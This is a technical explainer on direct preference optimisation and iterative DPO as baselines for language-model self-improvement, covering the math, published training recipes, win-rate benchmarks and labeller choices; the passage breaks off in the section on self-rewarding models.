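# Iterative DPO and its variants as baselines for self-improvement of language models

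## Preference training, DPO and win rates

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one response to the other. Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds, each time using new responses from the current model. Researchers who propose a new self-improvement method for language models usually compare it with iterative DPO. They usually report the result as a win rate, which is how often a language model acting as judge prefers the trained model's responses to those of a fixed opponent. A three-point gain in win rate can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what DPO optimises and what a win rate measures.

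### From preferences to a reward

To make a chat model, developers first train a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The result is a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training then adjusts that distribution using comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the response the labeller preferred (the winner, $y_w$) and the other response (the loser, $y_l$).

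A comparison gives an order, not a score. To get from orders to a quantity that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

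Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

DPO assumes that every response has a single score, which implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must also tend to beat C. Human choices do not always follow this pattern. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites Tversky's 1969 work on inconsistent human decisions and introduces a method, SPPO, that drops the assumption and works with the preference probabilities directly.

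The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

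The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference. Developers have usually maximised this objective with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training and several models in memory.

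### How DPO removes the reward model

The derivation starts from a result that earlier work had already established: the penalised objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average and divide everything by $-\beta$. For each prompt, maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

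Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy, with a normaliser $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Substituting it turns the quantity to minimise into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

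Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the winner and the loser. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

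$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*, which measures how much more or less likely the trained model is than the reference model to write a response. The loss has no KL term. The KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

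DPO trains the model by classification on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### A worked example, and what beta does

Partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a policy might give the winner of a pair $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it, a log-ratio of +2. It might give the loser about a twentieth of its reference probability, a log-ratio of −3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that a labeller prefers the winner is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$.

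How hard this pair still pulls on the model follows from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor in front of it is a weight, here $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. At the first update the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every log-ratio and margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. After that, a pair's weight falls towards 0 as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, and rises towards 1 if the model comes to rank it the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser without this weight, the model degenerated into repeating single words.

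| Case | $\beta$ | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partway through training | 0.1 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Same log-ratios, higher $\beta$ | 0.5 | +2 | −3 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both responses less likely | 0.1 | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

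In the DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratios to give rewards, so the same movement away from the reference policy counts for five times as much with $\beta = 0.5$ as with $\beta = 0.1$. When the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 5, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped by 85% from its starting value with $\beta = 0.5$, but by only about a quarter with $\beta = 0.1$. To model a 90% preference, the two log-ratios must differ by 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 4.4 when it is 0.5. A high $\beta$ therefore leaves the trained model closer to where it started.

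There is no agreed value for DPO's β parameter. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for Reddit summaries and said they had not meaningfully tuned it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) used 0.01 on the same task and described its settings as standard choices for DPO. A new method's reported win over DPO may therefore depend on which β the baseline used.

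### The winner can become less likely

In the last row of the table, the winner has fallen to about 14% of its reference probability, yet the margin, loss and weight are the same as for the model that made the winner seven times more likely. This is because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

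DPO routinely lowers the probability of preferred responses, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for four passes over the Reddit data and tracked the probability of each preferred response. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later pass. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of preferred responses also dropped on held-out test data. According to an analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often in the data than the current model implies it should.

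Any probability that the two responses lose together must go to other responses, because probabilities sum to one, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains. This is harmless if those other responses are paraphrases of the winner, but Razin and colleagues showed that they can also mean the opposite. They trained small and mid-sized models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations in the model, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the damage. Two responses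 that one model samples for the same prompt may well be similar in this sense, so training on a model's own outputs does not by itself prevent the problem.

Pipano and colleagues add a theoretical reason by proving that the DPO loss also corresponds to a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the solution to that problem gives each response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model.

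It is less clear how much this displacement harms performance in practice. After one pass over the data, a modified loss that lowers the probability of preferred responses less scored no better than plain DPO on the usual benchmarks. With overtraining, the DPO model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four, while the win rate with the modified loss stayed near 51%. Displacement looks tolerable over short training but dangerous over long training, which matters for any method that applies DPO repeatedly.

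### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

In the original DPO recipe, the preference pairs come from the reference policy, so at the start of training they resemble the model's own outputs. Many users instead download a public dataset of outputs from other models. In both cases the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the policy ends up generating text that looks nothing like the training pairs, while training continues to optimise the loss over an irrelevant distribution. The mistakes the model now makes never appear among the rejected responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds that the reference policy constrains the model less once the model has moved far from it, which is when the constraint would be most useful.

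The remedy is *on-policy data*, meaning pairs sampled from the model being trained or, in the looser definition of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), from a recent checkpoint. Iterative DPO supplies such data in batches, one per round. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, isolates the effect by using the same procedure to build pairs from different models' responses. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs built from its own responses. When the pairs came from another model's responses, it gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found that training on fresh samples generally did better for the same KL distance from the starting model.

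Newly sampled responses do not always improve DPO training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports cases in which a model's own responses did not help but responses further from its own distribution did, and argues that the diversity and quality of responses matter independently of their source. Sampling takes computation, and a weak model produces low-quality responses, which *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a source of instability. New responses can also be harder to label. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small labeller trained on a fixed set of human judgements performed better on the old responses than on new ones, because the new ones had become too different from those it had learned to rank.

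### What "self-improvement" means here

Rafailov and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether a DPO model could label its own responses and learn from prompts that no human had annotated. Much of the work now called self-improvement addresses that question. The term has both a strict and a loose sense.

In the strict sense of self-improvement, the model supplies both the responses and the feedback it trains on. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study a loop in which a model checks its own outputs, filters or reweights them based on those checks, and trains on the result. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) also requires the reward to come purely from the base model. The usual explanation for why this can work is that models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one, so training on their own judgements can improve their responses.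 The risk, which *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises, is that a model that judges its own responses will reinforce its own biases.

The loose sense is more common. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop repeats and runs without continuous human supervision. It allows reward models, automatic checkers and even teacher models. SPPO fits this definition because the model trains on its own responses to about 60,000 prompts, with a separate preference model of 0.4 billion parameters ranking the responses. Wu and colleagues rightly stress that they used no stronger language model such as GPT-4, but the preferences still come from outside the model being trained. *IPO* (2025), a paper on models that classify their own preferences, makes the same observation about many methods that emphasise self-guidance. In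 both the strict and loose senses, the model trains on its own outputs. If an outside labeller judges those outputs, some of the "self-improvement" may come from knowledge the labeller already had.

### Benchmarks and win rates

Three benchmarks recur in these comparisons. *AlpacaEval 2.0* consists of 805 instructions chosen to represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo also responds to each instruction, then acts as judge and gives a probability that the tested model's response is better than its own (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The *raw win rate* is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. The *length-controlled (LC) win rate* is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length.

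*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Papers on DPO usually report MT-Bench results as a score from 1 to 10 given by GPT-4, which doesn't require comparison with another model's answers.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *Arena-Hard* by automatically selecting 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). The judge compares each response with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. It does this twice, once in each order, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into scores. A second version has 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts and newer judges, according to SourcePulse's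 *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

A language model can stand in for human judges because the two agree fairly well. Zheng and colleagues measured over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people, about the rate at which people agree with each other. But the result depends on the judge's prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that human volunteers preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when the prompt asked only for the better summary, and 54% when it also asked for concision, so the change of wording turned a loss for DPO into a win. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

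## The iterative loop, step by step

With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds, one round of iterative DPO runs like this:

1. Draw a set of prompts.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current model, $\pi_t$.
3. Have the labeller score or rank the $K$ responses.
4. Choose a winner and a loser for each prompt and discard the other responses.
5. Train on those pairs with the DPO loss, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$.
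6. Go back to step 1 with $\pi_{t+1}$ as the current model.

Wu and colleagues used typical settings for both SPPO and the iterative DPO baseline they compared it with. They split about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three parts, one per round. The open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 generated five responses to each prompt. Their labeller, PairRM, compares two responses at a time, so they scored each response by its average advantage over the five and paired the highest with the lowest. Each round therefore produced about 100,000 responses and 20,000 training pairs. The model made one pass over those pairs before the next round began.

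A small laboratory can run this loop. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) timed a close variant called Direct Nash Optimization, whose practical version is iterative DPO with a stronger model's response added to the candidates. On four A100 GPUs, each round took three to four hours to generate responses, about two hours to rate them and six to eight hours to train. They used GPT-4o as the labeller and called it about 126,000 times over three rounds, with half of those calls used to write the extra responses.

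### Where the recipe came from

Xu, Lee and colleagues introduced Iterative DPO as a baseline in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (December 2023). They proposed a different training loss, the pairwise cringe loss, and trained with it in two rounds. For a fair comparison, they also gave DPO a second round and called the result Iterative DPO.

The first round was ordinary DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT. For the second round, the trained model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that preceded AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003 rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. The cringe loss reached 54.7%. These figures are averages over three runs. The second round added new prompts and a reward model as well as fresh responses,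 so DPO's 3.4-point gain does not measure the value of fresh responses alone.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, reached the same loop from theory in the same month. They treated preference training as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context (here the prompt), picks an action (the response) and gets feedback only on what it picked. They argue that training on a fixed dataset finds the best policy only if the dataset covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which is far too large to cover. Gathering comparisons in batches from the model as it improves avoids this requirement, and iterative DPO is one way to do that.

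Later papers copied the version from Snorkel AI, a data company. Hoang Tran and colleagues there trained and released Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO. They ran three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using PairRM as the labeller and pairing the top response with the bottom one. Wu and colleagues adopted this recipe, including Snorkel's division of the prompts, so that they could compare SPPO with it fairly. Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong, who had co-written the theoretical paper, then worked with other colleagues to publish *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for running the loop.

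### Choices within a round

Published recipes share the six steps and differ in most of the details. The table also includes *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the model writes its own prompts.

| | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, after Snorkel | Shen and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts per round | 20,000 (second round) | About 20,000 | Enough for 20,000 pairs | About 21,000 |
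| Candidates per prompt | 4 | 5 | Several | 5, plus one from GPT-4o |
| Labeller | Reward model | PairRM | PairRM | GPT-4o |
| Pairs | Best against worst | Best against worst | Best against worst | All pairs with a large enough score gap |
| Pairs from earlier rounds | Human-labelled pairs kept | None | None | A decaying share |
| Each round starts from | The SFT model | The last checkpoint | The last checkpoint | The last checkpoint |

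Wu and colleagues used each prompt in only one round to avoid overfitting, since a model trained on the same prompts three times can learn the preferred answers to those prompts instead of a general way of answering. Prompts run out this way, so Shen and colleagues had the model write new ones from examples. This did not reduce quality in a single-round test, where model-written prompts gave an LC win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 23.7% for UltraFeedback's prompts.

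Changing the prompts also makes the labeller's scores hard to compare between rounds. In Tsai and colleagues' Llama run, the average rating of GPT-4o's own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 out of 6 over three rounds, although GPT-4o had not changed. The later prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have rated its own responses lower as the student's responses beside them improved. A rising training score could likewise come from a change in the prompts or in how the labeller rates responses.

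One can also divide a fixed number of pairs into a few large rounds or many small ones. Shen and colleagues held the total constant and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each reached a higher peak and trained more stably. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round because smaller rounds brought only marginal gains.

**Replaying old pairs.** Tsai and colleagues mixed in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before. When they left the old pairs out, in a run that started from an SFT model, the LC win rate against GPT-4o fell from 44.9% to 35.0% and the raw win rate from 45.1% to 41.6%. They suggest that a model which no longer sees the old pairs returns to habits that training had already penalised. The ten-point gap in LC win rate is hard to dismiss, but they trained each version only once, so they don't know how much identical runs would differ. Replay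 also partly reintroduces the problem the loop is meant to solve, because the current model trains on responses that earlier versions generated. The Snorkel recipe does not use replay.

Sampling more responses widens the gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores for a prompt followed a bell curve, the best would beat the worst by an average of 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.3 with five, and 2.8 with eight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few responses. Tsai and colleagues varied $K$ from one to seven and found that the LC win rate changed by at most 2.1 points, with no trend.

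Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses also selects for the labeller's mistakes, because a response can score highest either because it is good or because the labeller overrated it. This risk is greatest when the candidates are nearly alike. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair were much more similar when the model being trained had written both than when they came from other models. They expect a reward model to rank such similar pairs less accurately, and suspect that forcing the model being trained to separate two near-identical responses produces overly large updates.

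**Margin filters.** At the first DPO update, every pair has the same weight, whether its scores are one point apart or six. A margin filter crudely accounts for the size of the gap by discarding pairs whose scores are too close, but it can discard too many. When Tsai and colleagues raised the required gap from one point to five on their scale of 0 to 6, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The average score of the rejected responses dropped from 3.7 to 0.9, so the remaining pairs mostly contrasted excellent responses with terrible ones.

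Even so, the LC win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% throughout. They capped training at 2,000 steps per round, which limited the use of the largest datasets, and again ran each setting once. Still, an eighty-fold cut in the data made surprisingly little difference, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting a new method's gain to how it chooses pairs.

Each round after the first can start from the SFT model or from the last checkpoint. Xu and colleagues returned to the SFT model for the second round and trained it on the old and new pairs together. This keeps damage from the first round out of the weights, but the old pairs are needed because the model must relearn everything. Continuing from the last checkpoint takes less compute and lets each round build on the one before, but it also carries forward whatever went wrong, including the drop in the probability of preferred responses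 that DPO tends to cause.

### What resetting the reference does

The starting weights and the reference policy are separate choices. A round can start from the last checkpoint and still use $\pi_0$ as the reference. Snorkel, like Tsai and colleagues, resets the reference to the last checkpoint every round, whereas Xiong and colleagues always keep $\pi_0$.

Suppose that the reward $r$ stays the same and that every round reaches its exact optimum. With a reset reference, the solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the update

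$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is again the normaliser. Each round multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward $r$ is fixed and the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, the optimum after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}$. A single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ would produce the same policy, so three rounds have an effective KL coefficient of $\beta/3$. If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, and later rounds help only by supplying better data for reaching it.

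Take a prompt with two responses that $\pi_0$ finds equally likely, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. The probability of the better response is then $\sigma(T)$ with a reset reference and $\sigma(1)$ with a fixed one:

| Rounds | Better response, reference reset | Better response, reference fixed | $\beta$ giving the reset result in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.5 |
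| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% | 0.1 |

Xiong and colleagues point out that, with enough rounds, Snorkel's design puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, as if there were no KL penalty. They compare it to classic policy-gradient methods that maximise the reward alone. They add that this can be undesirable because a model that purely maximises a safety reward, for instance, tends to refuse every request.

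The same arithmetic applies to the labeller's errors. If the labeller overrates long responses by 0.3 points, then with $\beta = 1$ one round multiplies the odds of a long response over an equally good short one by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$. If the reference is reset each round, three rounds multiply the odds by $e^{0.9} = 2.46$.

Real training follows this derivation only loosely. With $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round would put 99.995% of the probability on the better response in the example, and no published recipe trains long enough to reach that. The exact solution also assumes that the labeller sometimes prefers the worse response, as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A reward model instead labels a given pair the same way every time, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. In that case, a single pass at a low learning rate limits how far the model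 moves at least as much as $\beta$ does.

These complications should not change the direction of the effect, since resetting the reference removes the only term that refers to the original model. Resetting may also help, because Shen and colleagues think the loop works when the model that generates the data and the reference are both recent. But two papers that both report iterative DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ over three rounds may have used quite different restraints in training, so a reader has to check which reference each one used.

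### Iterative DPO is not online DPO

Guo and colleagues introduced online DPO in 2024. As Tsai and colleagues describe it, the model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the pair is used immediately for a DPO update. The model samples new pairs for every minibatch (the small group of examples used for one update), and the reference policy stays fixed.

Iterative DPO samples responses once per round, so they become more out of date with each update. With 20,000 pairs and the batch size of 64 that Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, a round contains about 310 updates, and the last one trains on responses the model generated about 310 updates earlier. With the batch size of 256 in Shen and colleagues, the lag is about 78 updates. In online DPO it is zero. The practical advantage of rounds is that one can generate all the responses in bulk, label them and then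 train, without switching between the three at every step. These figures don't measure how much sampling more often improves the result.

Papers use the names "online" and "iterative" inconsistently. Xiong and colleagues call their method "online iterative DPO" because the data arrives during training, although in batches. Tsai and colleagues cite the RLHF Workflow paper once as an example of iterative DPO and once as a source for their online DPO baseline. The important details in any given paper are how many updates the model makes between one sampling and the next and which reference model it uses.

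### Iterative DPO as imitation

With a fixed labeller, the loop might seem only to copy the labeller's preferences into the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make this idea precise in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They define an expert policy from the labeller's reward, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$, and argue that every round of iterative DPO with a reset reference brings the model closer to it. They conclude that this expert policy sets a capability ceiling for such methods.

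Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a related method that treats the answers in a fixed dataset as winners and the model's own answers as losers. The exact SPIN update multiplies each response's probability by $(\pi^*/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that generated the dataset and $\pi_t$ is the current model. As the model approaches $\pi^*$, this ratio approaches 1 and the updates shrink toward zero, so SPIN can reasonably be described as imitating an expert.

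In iterative DPO the factor is $e^{r/\beta}$ in every round. The proof that the model keeps approaching the expert assumes that $\pi^*$ earns the highest possible average reward. It generally does not, because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response, and a policy that always chose the best one would earn more. The inequality in the proof therefore holds only while the model earns no more reward than the expert. In the two-response example, the expert chooses the better response 73% of the time. The model matches it exactly after one round, then moves away, to 88% after the second round and 95% after the third.

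The expert $\pi^*$ can also be a poor policy to imitate. If a prompt has one good response and a million bad ones whose rewards are each 5 points lower, $\pi^*$ gives the good response a probability of only about 0.015%, because there are so many bad ones.

The reset derivation does imply a different ceiling. With a fixed reward and exact updates, the model moves towards whichever response the labeller scores highest among those to which $\pi_0$ assigns nonzero probability. The loop can take the model well past $\pi^*$ in reward, but it cannot correct the labeller's ranking.

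## Who labels the pairs

The choice of labeller largely determines what the model can learn and whether the result counts as self-improvement, because the loop cannot correct the labeller's ranking. The labeller can be an external preference model, a stronger language model or the model being trained. In tasks such as mathematics, a check against the correct answer can label the pairs. SPIN does not use a labeller.

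### An external preference model

The Snorkel recipe and SPPO both use PairRM, a public release of a ranker that Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) designed in *LLM-Blender* to pick the best answer from several chatbots. Most reward models score one response at a time, but PairRM takes the prompt and two responses together and scores both. The difference between the scores measures its confidence that one response is better. Jiang and colleagues argue that good responses often differ too subtly for separate scoring to work. The result can change with the order of the two responses, so PairRM compares each pair in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons for five responses.

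In the original experiments, the ranker learned to favour the response more similar to a reference answer. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset, so even a small ranker can carry information from a much larger model.

PairRM supplies preferences but no responses to copy, so training with it is self-improvement in the loose sense.

### A stronger model that ranks and writes

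Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Tsai and colleagues re-implemented in 2026, takes more from outside. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Like SPPO, DNO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every response has a single score. It rewards a response for how often it would beat a response from the current policy:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

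The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Each round makes the same update as iterative DPO with a reset reference, except that the reward changes with the policy. If a round reaches its exact optimum, the labeller prefers the new policy's response to the old one's at least half the time.

In the theoretical version, the modelled preference for each pair should match $\sigma(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2))$. Both rewards are win rates between 0 and 1, so without rescaling this target never exceeds $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. A few samples don't give accurate estimates of these win rates, so the practical version labels one response in each pair the winner and the other the loser, keeps only pairs with a large gap in rating, and trains with the DPO loss. Rosset and colleagues call it "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm".

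"Direct Nash Optimization" used GPT-4 Turbo to label its pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo rated six responses side by side on a six-point scale. The student, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote five of them, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sixth. The winner in each pair had to score at least 5, and the loser had to score at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the student wrote the winner.

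Three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 22.6%. A second run, with about ten times as many prompts over six rounds, reached 33.1%, but its final MT-Bench score was 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88. GPT-4 Turbo, whose preferences the student was trained on, is also the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

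DNO learns from a stronger model, but not only by imitating it. By the third round, the student's response beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of the new training pairs. Rosset and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs that GPT-4 Turbo's answer won. This lowered the raw win rate after three rounds from 25.0% to 19.2%, and they conclude that the student must also learn from its own wins. But the LC win rate was only one point lower, at 21.6%, and the responses were about 20% shorter, so much of the apparent benefit of including the student's wins may come from longer responses.

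### Fixed answers that always win

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs only a dataset of prompts and answers because it always labels the dataset's answer as preferred over the model's own. SPIN trains with essentially the DPO loss and resets the reference model each round.

Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned with SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same data. Over four rounds, the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Further SFT on the dialogues gained no more than a point, so the model learned more when answers it had already seen were contrasted with its own responses. The gains shrank from round to round, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of answers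 limits how far the model can improve. They describe the target answers as human data, but OpenAI's models had generated the UltraChat dialogues, so in this experiment SPIN too was learning from stronger models.

If a method always labels the same answer the winner, that label becomes wrong as soon as the model writes something better. Rosset and colleagues re-ran SPIN with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the winners, and it reached an LC win rate of 16.2%, compared with 22.6% for DNO. In another run, they kept only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer was better than the model's by a required margin. The last round produced just 9,900 such pairs, while SPIN would have created about 100,000 from the same responses.

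Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. The SPIN re-run scored slightly higher than DNO on MT-Bench, 7.55 to 7.48. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the re-run lost almost 19 points and DNO about 9, whereas the original SPIN model had gained more than 10. SPIN's effect evidently depends on how the dataset's answers compare with what the starting model can already do.

### The model as its own judge

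Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B label its own responses. They prompted it to score each response out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. In each DPO round, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times. They paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores and discarded ties. The two DPO rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

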